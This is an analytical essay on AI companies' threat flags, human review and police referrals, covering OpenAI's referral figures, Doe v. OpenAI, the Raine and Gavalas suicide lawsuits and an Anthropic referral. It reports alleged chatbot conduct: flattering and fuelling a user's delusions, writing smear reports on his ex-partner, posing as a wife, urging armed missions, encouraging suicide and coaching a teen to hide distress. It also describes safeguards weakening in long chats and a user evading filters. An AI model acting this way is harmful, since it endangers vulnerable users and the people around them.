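In a post of 30 October, OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that pace, the yearly total would exceed 800, at least 27 times the number the Journal reported for the period before the change.

User growth can't explain a 27-fold rise, because 27 times 800 million users is more than twice the world's population. The looser criteria are the obvious explanation, but OpenAI's promised reassessment of its automated systems may have contributed, since more flags would lead to more referrals even if the criteria hadn't changed. The two figures also may not count quite the same thing. Still, OpenAI seems to have made roughly the change that the investigators at the summer meeting wanted, and to have gone a good deal further.

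The increase probably also changed who decides. Executives can discuss 20 or 30 cases a year in person. They can hardly do that with two a day, so they must leave most decisions to the people who read the conversations, whoever officially has the authority. Executives could still take over the most sensitive or contested cases.

OpenAI claims that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and links to two news reports as evidence. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other, as Rijo summarises it, is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with a court-ordered bracelet and a ban on approaching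 his son.

The case shows that a referral from an American company can reach the right police force in another country and lead to an arrest. It is less clear whether the referral prevented a killing. The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies might show whether he was using ChatGPT to write fiction or whether it was encouraging him. The referral may have saved a child, but if the accusation is wrong, the farmer lost almost eight weeks of his life and contact with his son over things he wrote to a chatbot.

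OpenAI does not break down the 200 referrals by country, type of threat or outcome, and gives no figure for any earlier quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that the post does not count banned accounts, which would show how often the company closes an account without telling the police. The total alone can easily give false assurance, because it rises whether OpenAI catches more dangerous people or reports more harmless ones.

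OpenAI may provide better figures in a Community Safety Report, which it has promised for early 2027 and every six months after that. The first report will cover the second half of 2026. But OpenAI has committed only to sharing "meaningful findings" and relevant data, and Rijo points out that this lets the company decide what is meaningful.

### The cost of a looser rule

An invented example illustrates what the two sides at the summer meeting disagreed about. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 users in a year, 10 of whom will go on to attack someone. A strict rule selects 5 of the 10 attackers and wrongly selects 0.5% of the other 9,990 users. A loose rule selects everyone the strict rule does, but its totals are higher, at 8 of the attackers and 5% of the others.

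| | Strict rule | Loose rule | Added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers referred | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Harmless users referred | about 50 | about 500 | about 450 |
| Share of referrals that are right | about 1 in 11 | about 1 in 63 | about 1 in 151 |

Under either rule, most of the people OpenAI reported would be harmless because attackers are so rare. This would be true even if the reviewers were good at their jobs. Under the loose rule, OpenAI would wrongly report only one harmless user in twenty, but there are so many harmless users that these mistakes would far outnumber the attackers.

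The last column matters most for anyone choosing between the rules. Loosening the rule adds 3 attackers and 450 harmless people, or 150 mistaken referrals for each extra attacker. To decide whether that is worthwhile, let *p* be the chance that a user will attack, *s* the chance that a referral stops the attack, *H* the harm the attack would do, and *F* the harm of a mistaken referral. A referral does more good than harm on average if

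*p* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Among users whom only the loose rule selects, there are 150 harmless people for every attacker, so *s* × *H* must be more than 150 times *F*. If the police stop one attack in three, the harm of an attack must be more than 450 times the harm of a mistaken referral. For users whom the strict rule selects, the same calculation gives 30 times.

This supports the investigators' case more than the figure of 1 in 63 might suggest. Van Rootselaar killed eight people and wounded 27, and many people would accept 450 unnecessary conversations with a police officer to prevent an attack like that. A rule can be worth having even if nearly all of its referrals are mistaken, so a long list of false alarms would not show that the investigators were wrong to ask for more referrals.

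The lawyers could accept every number in the table and still object, because *F* can be much larger than the harm of an awkward conversation. If each of the 450 people spent 54 days in custody, as the Brazilian farmer did, they would lose about 67 years between them. Some might meet armed officers at the door. The table also leaves out users who stop confiding in a chatbot because it might report them. But the lawyers can't claim that the strict rule protects the innocent in general, because it reports ten harmless people for every attacker and misses half of the attackers.

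The results also depend on how many users will attack. If only 1 of the 10,000 will, and each rule is as accurate as before, about 1 in 101 referrals under the strict rule is correct, compared with about 1 in 626 under the loose rule. A company that sends more borderline conversations to its reviewers may lower the proportion of attackers among the users they review, because the extra users are likely to be less dangerous on average. Neither OpenAI nor its critics know the true proportion.

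The two sides should find it easier to agree on ways to improve the trade-off itself. Reviewers with better judgement might select 8 of the 10 attackers while wrongly selecting only 0.5% of the others, which would make about 1 referral in 7 correct. OpenAI's use of mental health and behavioural experts might help, even as its looser criteria increase mistakes. The police could reduce *F* by checking their own records before they visit anyone. In Van Rootselaar's case, they would have found records of earlier mental health visits and seized guns. In most other cases, they would presumably find nothing, and those users would still have lost some privacy but might avoid a police visit.

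OpenAI is also adding responses that do less harm when they are wrong. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's receive an alert if the company deactivates the teenager's account over violence. Those parents can then check the teenager's bedroom, but without such an alert, ending a chat or banning a user notifies nobody who could step in.

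OpenAI may not learn from experience where the threshold should be, because it mostly hears about the people it should have reported but didn't. If one of them kills someone, the failure becomes public. But the police may never tell OpenAI that someone it reported was harmless, and that person may never learn why the officers came. If no attack follows a referral, the user may have been harmless, or the police may have stopped them. After a shooting, then, OpenAI is under pressure to report more people, and it would need to ask the police what became of its referrals to know when it was reporting too many.

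## Doe v. OpenAI: a suspension reversed by a human reviewer

In a lawsuit filed in April 2026 under the name Jane Doe, a San Francisco woman alleges that OpenAI suspended her ex-boyfriend's ChatGPT account in August 2025, after an automated system flagged it for "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee restored it the next day. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI left the ban in place. Doe says her ex-boyfriend went on to stalk and threaten her for months, and that OpenAI did nothing when she asked for help. The court papers refer to him only as "the user".

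No court has ruled on whether her account is true. Her lawyers concede in a footnote to Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) that she has no direct access to the user's conversations. She knows about his dealings with OpenAI because he blind-copied her on his emails to the company. The emails her lawyers quote are good evidence of what OpenAI told him, but the lawyers' claims about what its staff saw or thought are mostly inference.

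### The flag and the reversal

The user was a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur who became convinced, after months of heavy ChatGPT use, that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. Doe alleges that GPT-4o, the OpenAI model he was using, encouraged this belief, told him that powerful people were watching him, and rated him a "level 10 in sanity". It also allegedly wrote dozens of reports about her styled as psychological assessments, one of which scored his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and clients.

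On 28 August 2025 OpenAI emailed the user that it was closing his account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed at once. OpenAI refused the appeal later that day, saying it had decided after "carefully reviewing your account", and told him it would consider no further requests. The next day it wrote, "We have determined that we incorrectly deactivated your account access", and apologised for the inconvenience.

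Doe's lawyers allege that a member of the safety team reviewed the account and called the suspension a "mistake". The emails they quote don't include that word or any explanation of who reversed the suspension or why.

Doe's lawyers also allege that the account the reviewer saw contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". Their evidence is a screenshot that the user sent Doe on about 25 September, almost four weeks after the reversal. Elsewhere in the complaint, they use the same titles as evidence that he was becoming more dangerous after OpenAI restored his account. The reviewer could have seen these conversations only if they were already in the account in August.

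The second title may be less sinister than it looks. The law professor Eugene Volokh guesses in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) that it refers to the user's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses. A list of files that the user sent to OpenAI supports this guess, since it includes one called "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea". It is harder to find an innocent explanation for "Violence list expansion", but a title alone doesn't show what the conversation contained.

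Doe's lawyers have better support for their claim that the chat history named someone the user was stalking. By the end of August he had sent OpenAI a link to one of the ChatGPT reports, and that report identified Doe by her full name. It is unproven whether his conversations named other targets.

### The warnings that followed

OpenAI received several more warnings about the user, some of them in his own emails.

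| Date | What OpenAI received | Response, according to the court papers and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | An automated flag for "Mass Casualty Weapons" | It suspended the account, then restored it the next day |
| By 31 August | An email from the user linking to a report on Doe | It gave him advice on logging in |
| Soon afterwards | An email calling his access "a matter of life or death" | It restored his paid subscription |
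| 13 November | Doe's own report | Customer support acknowledged it |
| 8 April 2026 | A request from Doe's lawyers | It suspended the account that day or the next |

The user wrote to OpenAI's Trust and Safety team because the company had restored his account but not his paid subscription. He linked to a report on Doe, which he described as "AI scientific research". The team told him to check that he was logged into the right account and to send a screen recording if the problem continued. He replied that he was writing 215 scientific papers "so fast I don't even have time to read". A safety team had more reason to open the link than a billing worker would, especially since OpenAI had suspended the user over weapons a few days earlier.

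On 13 November he sent the company an email titled "CRIMINAL_DISCOVERY", alleging a century of wrongdoing in medicine, and again copied Doe. She forwarded it to the same addresses that day with a report of her own. She gave his name and email address, called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker", and said he had been using ChatGPT for seven months to write and spread false reports about her. She warned that ChatGPT was making his delusions worse and asked OpenAI to ban him permanently.

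Customer support, rather than the Trust and Safety team, answered the next day. The reply, signed "Jomar", called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and assured her that OpenAI was reviewing it. Edelson PC writes that she heard nothing more.

Her lawyers state that the account was still active and unrestricted in April, and OpenAI's statement that it suspended the account that month suggests they are right. OpenAI's silence alone wouldn't prove that it did nothing, because a company may have privacy reasons for not telling one person what it has done about another's account.

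Doe's November report was mainly about harassment, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. The most explicit threats came later. On 31 December the user left a voicemail telling her that her time was running out and threatening her with prison and injury to her legs, and in January he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" Also on 31 December, he sent her and her family a message in Base64, a common way of encoding data as plain text. Doe alleges that he used ChatGPT to encode it. The decoded message said that she "has since disappeared and I have no evidence she was alive today". A classifier that scored only that sentence might not have flagged it, but a reviewer who had also read Doe's report would probably have seen a threat.

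### The arrest and the court's order

Police arrested the user later in January. According to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), he faced four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat and assault with a deadly weapon. A criminal court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but the state took too long to transfer him from jail. On 8 April 2026 the court ordered his release and dismissed the charges. Doe's lawyers told Volokh that he contacted her immediately and that she now had armed security (*Why the Pseudonymity in Doe v. OpenAI?*, 2026). One of the lawyers said the user had threatened her again, Dupré reports in *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*.

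Her lawyers argue that the arrest confirms the August suspension was necessary, because bomb threats fit the "Mass Casualty Weapons" category. The arrest is good evidence that the man was dangerous, but not that he was flagged for the right kind of danger. People can threaten to bomb a building without having a bomb or knowing how to make one, and the lawyers don't connect the threats to any particular ChatGPT conversation.

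On the day of his release, the lawyers asked OpenAI to close his account, warn other possible victims and the police, and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI says it suspended the account that day, but the lawyers say it agreed to do so only on 9 April, after they told the company they were going to court. The lawyers then applied for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until a court can hold a fuller hearing.

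Judge Harold Kahn granted a temporary order on 13 April. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April. The reported terms do not require OpenAI to warn anyone, and the order is not a finding that OpenAI was negligent. A judge deciding whether to grant such an order weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side might suffer in the meantime, and keeping one account closed does OpenAI very little harm.

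OpenAI objected that barring a person from using ChatGPT for any purpose could violate the constitutional right to free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy takes this concern seriously, partly because the user was not a party to the case and could not defend himself. But closing the account voluntarily, as OpenAI had done in August, would not raise this problem.

In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it was reviewing the lawsuit, had suspended the "relevant user accounts" and had improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It did not explain the reversal or say what happened to Doe's report.

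Two outside lawyers disagreed about Doe's chances in Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026). Robert Tauler called the link between OpenAI's conduct and her injuries "very attenuated". The harassment had begun months before the reversal, and a person can leave a threatening voicemail without a chatbot's help. Nathan Mubasher thought the reversal would be harder to defend than anything ChatGPT wrote, because a person made it "with full information", though Doe's lawyers have not shown that the reviewer had it.

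Kahn's order is the latest ruling in the published coverage, which does not give the outcome of the May hearing. In January, the same court held a hearing on coordinating other lawsuits over ChatGPT, but Doe sued too late to be included. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) puts the number of those other lawsuits at 12.

### How a review can remove a protection

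If Doe is right about the reviewer, a person looked at this case and removed a protection that software had put in place. That doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer was careless.

The reviewer may have checked only whether the flagged category was correct. The files the user sent to OpenAI include one on "Aerosol Mechanics, Airway Biology" and several about suffocation. A classifier looking for chemical or biological weapons could easily mistake such writing for weapons research. The reviewer would then have been right to call the flag a false positive, but would have restored the account of a man who was dangerous for a different reason. This is conjecture, because the conversations behind the flag are not public, but it fits the emails, in which OpenAI called the suspension incorrect without mentioning harassment.

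The reviewer may also have seen only part of the history. In July the user had boasted of giving ChatGPT "thousands of hours" of input, far more than anyone could read in a day. Even if he was exaggerating, the reviewer almost certainly relied on a selection, presumably the flagged conversations. The record doesn't show whether that selection included the material about Doe.

An appeals process built to correct wrongful bans could make both problems worse. Reviewers hear from the suspended user but not from anyone he is harassing, who won't know there is an appeal. If their job is to find mistaken bans, they may also look harder for reasons to lift a ban than to keep it. But the emails support this explanation least, because OpenAI refused the user's appeal and closed his case before it reversed the suspension.

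It is unclear why OpenAI reopened the case overnight. It may have had a second level of review, or it may have found a fault in its classifier and restored many accounts together, in which case perhaps nobody read this user's conversations. Edelson PC has asked the court for OpenAI's internal communications about the flag and the reversal, which would probably show what happened.

Better detection of harassment, though not of weapons, might also have helped. As far as the emails show, OpenAI's systems never flagged the months of reports about a named woman. A harassment flag would have given the reviewer a reason to keep the account closed even if the weapons flag was wrong.

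### Whether anyone joined the warnings

Warnings that look weak separately can be strong together. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is a serious danger to someone, that an automated flag is 50 times as common among dangerous users as among harmless ones, and that a report from a victim is 100 times as common. These numbers are invented. With a flag alone, the odds that the user is dangerous are about 1 to 200, and with a report alone they are about 1 to 100. If the two warnings are independent, their effects multiply:

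1/10,000 × 50 × 100 = 1/2

The odds are now 1 to 2, or a one in three chance. If a company sends the flag to one team and the report to another, it may therefore dismiss both, even though a reviewer who saw them together would investigate immediately.

If the flag came from essays about breathing, it would be weak evidence of violence, and the calculation would overstate the danger. The link between Doe's report and the user's own August email was more useful. Both went to the Trust and Safety team and concerned the same man, the same woman and the same kind of document. Doe had supplied the user's email address, so finding his earlier messages should have taken minutes.

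Nothing in the court papers shows that OpenAI connected the warnings. Customer support replied to Doe and, according to her lawyers, did not mention any earlier warning. In April, according to Bloomberg Government, OpenAI said it had suspended the account when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with its having acknowledged a report five months earlier. Someone may have connected the warnings and decided against a ban, but that would be worse for OpenAI.

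Companies can't ban everyone an ex-partner reports, because some complaints are malicious and a stalker can report his victim. Here the user had already sent OpenAI a document that portrayed Doe as the abuser, so the company had accusations from both sides. But it also had his conversations, and could have checked them to see whether he was producing the reports she described.

### The case for quick reversals

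OpenAI could reply that automated suspensions are often wrong, so most of those appealed need to be corrected quickly. Dangerous users are rare enough that most flags may be false positives, and a weapons classifier will probably flag some chemists and novelists. A mistaken suspension can cut them off from work they depend on. The "high volume of requests" in OpenAI's email is consistent with frequent mistakes, but it doesn't establish how many appeals are justified.

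A narrow review also protects users' privacy. If a classifier misreads a student's chemistry question, the student would not want a stranger to search months of their conversations for other offences.

These are good reasons to restore most accounts quickly, but OpenAI could still keep a note of the flag, so that any later complaint about the user goes to a safety reviewer. It could also require a second reviewer for the few categories where a mistake might lead to deaths, though users it had suspended wrongly would wait slightly longer.

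The August reversal may therefore have been reasonable, depending on what the reviewer saw. If Doe's account of November is accurate, OpenAI's failure to act that month is much harder to defend, because a victim had told the company whose conversations to read and what to look for.

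## Raine and Gavalas: self-harm flags and the missing human response

Jane Doe could warn OpenAI because she knew what her ex-boyfriend was writing about her. When users are mainly a danger to themselves, there may be nobody outside the conversation to warn the company, so more depends on how it responds to its own flags. Two families who each lost a relative to suicide allege that a chatbot company's systems flagged his conversations many times and that nobody there stepped in.

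### The flags on Adam Raine's conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and killed himself on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Tech Policy Press quotes the same figures from the original complaint.

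These scores measure the classifier's confidence that a message contains self-harm content, not the writer's risk of dying. But anyone who opened Adam's account would have seen far more than one high score. ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores facts about a user between chats, had allegedly recorded that he was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". In March, and again a week before his death, he uploaded photographs of injuries, which his parents' lawyers say the system correctly identified as signs of self-harm.

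The lawyers also say the flags increased from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. A system that tracked only the proportion of flagged messages might have missed this apparent warning, because Adam's use of ChatGPT grew about as fast, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. If each chat was one message, 20 flags a week would be about 1% of his messages in April.

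The source of these figures is unclear. The lawyers write that OpenAI tracked Adam's crisis "in real-time", but they attribute one important score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which is also available to outside developers. They may have run his chats through that tool after his death, in which case the figures would show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not what it had flagged while he was alive. OpenAI's internal logs should show whether the scores date from before his death.

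They say the tool gave a score of 0% to a photograph that Adam uploaded in his last conversation and that showed he was preparing to kill himself. A better image classifier might have stopped ChatGPT from discussing the picture with him, but it would probably not have brought anyone to him in time, because he sent it at about 4:30 a.m. and his mother found his body a few hours later. If the photograph of his injuries on 4 April had been sent to reviewers, they would have had a week to act.

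The lawyers say OpenAI's systems "never stopped any conversations with Adam". They point out that ChatGPT refused other requests, such as those for the full text of a copyrighted book.

### OpenAI's answer

In its court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI cited Adam's statements that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around its safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

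OpenAI's main defence is that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

This is good evidence that ChatGPT did not simply encourage him. But it also means the model responded to signs of suicide risk more than 100 times, and in its reported defence OpenAI doesn't mention any of those responses bringing in a human. If Adam had already tried talking to the people ChatGPT suggested, repeating the advice was unlikely to help much.

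In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the lawyers for Raine's parents quoted his chats selectively. The company gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public can't read them, but added in December that the family wanted only part of them to stay sealed.

The case is still at an early stage. In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped it with other lawsuits over ChatGPT. The latest reported step came in August, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

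### The 38 flags on Jonathan Gavalas's account

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, killed himself on 2 October 2025 after about seven weeks of heavy use of Gemini, Google's chatbot. His father sued Google in March 2026, also through Edelson PC. The lawyers allege that Gemini played the part of his wife and convinced him that federal agents were watching him. It then allegedly sent him, armed with knives, to a storage centre near Miami's airport to destroy a truck and leave no witnesses, but no truck came. The lawyers say that a few days later Gemini persuaded him that he could join it by dying.

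News reports seem to disagree about whether Google's systems detected any of this. Fortune (2026) quotes the lawsuit's claim that "no self-harm detection was triggered". But the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, also citing the lawsuit, reports that Google flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and never restricted it.

The Herald published the figure of 38 flags on 4 March, the day the father sued and a day before Fortune's article, so it was not a later correction to the early coverage. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life* calls the flags "sensitive query" markers and describes them as indicators of self-harm, violence or illegal activity.

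Both statements can be true if a "sensitive query" marker is only a label and the lawyers use "self-harm detection" to mean a safeguard that responds to danger. Google's system could have labeled a message and stored it without doing anything else. The label is also broad enough that many of the 38 flags may have concerned the knives and the missions rather than suicide. Google didn't explain in its public statement what the marker does, so the 38 flags don't prove that anyone at the company received an alert.

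It is unclear whether anyone at Google reviewed the exchanges. IBTimes UK writes that, according to the lawsuit, no human ever did. In the passage Fortune quotes, the lawyers say only that no human "ever intervened", which would also be true if a reviewer had read the chats and done nothing. Another Fortune article (2026) reports that the father's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said it was not clear whether the most alarming conversations had ever reached Google's reviewers. A reviewer may have misjudged the case, or there may have been no reviewer.

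Google replies in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline "many times". If so, either the model or a separate system must have recognised the subject of self-harm before suggesting a hotline, so it isn't literally true that nothing detected it. A Google representative also told the Herald that the conversation was fantasy role-play. The father's lawyers say that Gavalas asked Gemini whether it was role-play and that the chatbot answered no.

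Google's statement links to an evaluation in which Gemini 3 was the only model to pass every critical test on self-harm. But Gavalas was using Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model.

Google has asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that people can't sue over a "hazard" found in words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose AI model, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026) reports that the father's side says Gemini's output is not speech. Coverage published through July 2026 reports no ruling on the request.

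### Changing the reply or calling a person

Both companies defend themselves by pointing to what the chatbot wrote. A flag can change a chatbot's reply without involving a human. The company's software might block an answer, add a hotline number or hand the conversation to a more careful model. A chatbot can also suggest a hotline without a separate flag, because it is trained to do so when someone mentions suicide. These automated responses are instant and inexpensive, and no stranger has to read a private conversation. They may well be enough for most people who mention suicide to a chatbot.

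A flag can also send the conversation to a human reviewer, who can read weeks of messages together and contact someone outside the chat. This takes longer and the user loses some privacy, but it doesn't depend on the user deciding to seek help.

A company that relies only on the chatbot's reply is depending on the same model that may be making things worse. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The chatbot might suggest a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. Edelson PC cites test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5, a later model. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on single requests for self-harm instructions but 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges. By March, the lawyers say, Adam was spending almost four hours a day on ChatGPT.

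Repeating a referral also becomes less useful each time the user ignores it. Suppose that half of suicidal users have a 20% chance of calling a hotline each time a chatbot suggests it, and that the other half never call. These numbers are invented. After ten suggestions without a call, the chance that a user belongs to the half who never call is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.90

The first referral had a 10% chance of working, but the eleventh has only about a 2% chance. A chatbot usually can't tell whether someone has called. Still, if a user keeps returning to talk about suicide after many referrals, the company has good reason to try something else. OpenAI and Google cite the number of referrals as evidence of their care, but they could have used it to trigger human review.

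AI companies can't send every mention of suicide to a human reviewer. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each person, OpenAI would need about 5,000 of them working full-time.

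A stricter trigger would require far fewer reviewers. They could treat Adam's 377 flags as one case, since all came from the same account. He had 23 messages flagged with over 90% confidence, so a rule requiring ten would eventually have selected him while excluding most people who mention suicide once after a bad day. OpenAI could have applied such a rule, and also given priority to users it knew were under 18, without a better classifier.

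### The options when a user is at risk

Crisis resources are the mildest option. In the United States this usually means 988, a suicide and crisis line that anyone can call or text. Google made its crisis resources more prominent in 2026. CTV News reports that users can reach a hotline with one click and that the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that clinical experts helped develop the new design. Google's philanthropic arm also promised crisis hotlines $30 million over three years. These changes should help people who are willing to call but put it off. They would probably have done less for Gavalas, who Google says had already received many referrals.

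The company can instead end the chat. Gavalas's father wants the court to make Google shut down conversations automatically when its systems flag self-harm. His lawyers say Gemini kept encouraging Gavalas even after he wrote, near the end, that he was terrified of dying. If so, a shutdown would at least have stopped the encouragement. But it might also leave a suicidal person alone in a crisis, and Gavalas, who believed the chatbot was his wife, might have taken its silence very badly.

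According to Edelson PC, ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but from May 2024 OpenAI instructed it never to "change or quit the conversation" when the subject came up. A sensible middle course would be for a chatbot to refuse to discuss methods of self-harm, however the user asks, but keep talking about everything else. This would address much of the Raines' complaint about copyrighted books without ending the conversation.

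Human review would let someone notice when the chatbot's replies were failing. The Gavalas lawsuit also seeks human review, at least for crisis-level conversations. But a reviewer who can only send a suicidal user another hotline number adds very little. Review is useful mainly because it lets the company decide whether to contact a relative or emergency services.

### Police and the fear of being reported

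In an August 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were weaker in long conversations. It also wrote that it might refer threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases because people's conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

There is a safety argument for this policy as well as a privacy one. In *It Is Never Okay to Talk About Suicide* (2020), the psychologists Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent feared practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalisation, and fewer cited shame. The study was small and covered only people who had hidden such thoughts. Because it concerned therapists and hospitals, it can't show how many people would stop confiding in a chatbot that might call the police. But police often take people to hospital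 in such cases, so the fear is likely to carry over to chatbots.

If users stop mentioning suicide, a company loses the chance to call the police, its classifiers have nothing to flag, and its chatbot has no reason to suggest a hotline. Someone who would have accepted help from a counsellor may then get no help.

Police visits can also go badly, as Mason Marks warned about suicide detection on social media. Gavalas had knives and believed that federal agents were after him, so an unannounced visit would have endangered both him and the officers. Yet he was a strong candidate for a referral, because he had allegedly gone armed to a place where Gemini had told him to stage a deadly crash. A reviewer who checked for only one kind of danger could have missed another, as may have happened in the Doe case, and protected Gavalas's privacy without learning that other people were at risk.

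Crisis lines rarely call the emergency services. The 988 line does so on fewer than 2% of calls, according to US government figures. Its counsellors can ask callers what they intend to do and agree on a plan with them, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI or Google mostly has to guess from a transcript. This is a reason for chatbot companies to connect users directly to counsellors where they can, and to leave police visits for the few cases in which someone is about to die and nobody else can reach them.

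### Telling a parent or a trusted contact

A relative or friend may be able to help without the risks of a police visit. Adam seems to have wanted someone to step in at one point. His parents' lawyers say he told ChatGPT that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to. Privacy is a weak reason not to alert a relative or friend when a 16-year-old has written that he wants somebody to know.

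OpenAI changed its position on teenagers within weeks of the lawsuit. In September 2025 Altman wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. Later that month OpenAI introduced parental controls. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, a small team of trained reviewers reads any case the system flags as possible self-harm. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, they alert the parent by email, text message and phone notification. The Trusted Contact scheme later let adults choose someone to be alerted in a similar way.

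Under these rules, Adam's photograph of 4 April might have led to a message to his parents within hours or days, but only if they had already linked their accounts to his with his agreement. Parents who think of ChatGPT as a homework tool see little need to do that, and a teenager with something to hide has good reason to refuse. The alerts are therefore most likely to reach families who already talk about such things.

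Trusted contacts have a similar weakness. Even if Google had offered such a scheme, it would have helped Gavalas only if he had named someone before he became delusional and had not removed them afterwards. Adults have little reason to name a contact while they are well, and may no longer trust anybody by the time they are very unwell. Gemini allegedly told Gavalas, for example, that his father was a foreign intelligence asset.

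Alerting parents can also do harm. Some teenagers are suicidal because of what happens at home, and a message to an abusive parent could make things worse. Reviewers have only the teenager's side and little time to judge it. Even if OpenAI tells parents very little, the alert itself reveals that the teenager may be suicidal. Still, most parents would want to know, and a mistaken alert to a caring parent leads only to an awkward conversation.

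EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a November 2026 lawsuit about a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages a month with Gemini on a school-issued laptop. Her lawyers allege that the chatbot helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family, and that neither her parents nor the school received an alert. The claims are untested. But identifying her and reaching her parents should have been easier than in Adam's case, because a school knows which student has which laptop and how to telephone the parents.

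## The Florida arrest, and what six companies say about referral

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a Claude user in Florida to the police, and sheriff's deputies arrested her within days. An automated system had flagged her messages, people had read them, and someone had decided to act. In the earlier cases, the process had stopped at one of these steps. Nobody has shown that the woman in Florida would have hurt anyone, so the referral may have prevented a shooting or brought a felony charge against someone who was only angry.

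### The messages and the arrest

The woman is 30 and comes from Bonita Springs. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, quotes two of her messages from the arrest report. At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September she allegedly told Claude that she was immediately going to "shoot up the sheriff's", meaning the Lee County Sheriff's Office. About 20 hours later she allegedly wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day.

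Investigators wrote that Anthropic monitors chats for key phrases and possible threats, that the woman's messages went to human reviewers because of their severity, and that the reviewers told the police (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). Deputies detained her at home without incident, and Sheriff Carmine Marceno said she later explained that she uses AI like a "diary". Anthropic has not commented publicly, so the only account of what happened inside the company comes from the police.

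Court records show that a felony charge of making a written threat of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism was filed on 30 September. Tom's Hardware found the entry, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The court appointed a public defender and set an arraignment for 2 November, but published coverage doesn't report what happened then or since.

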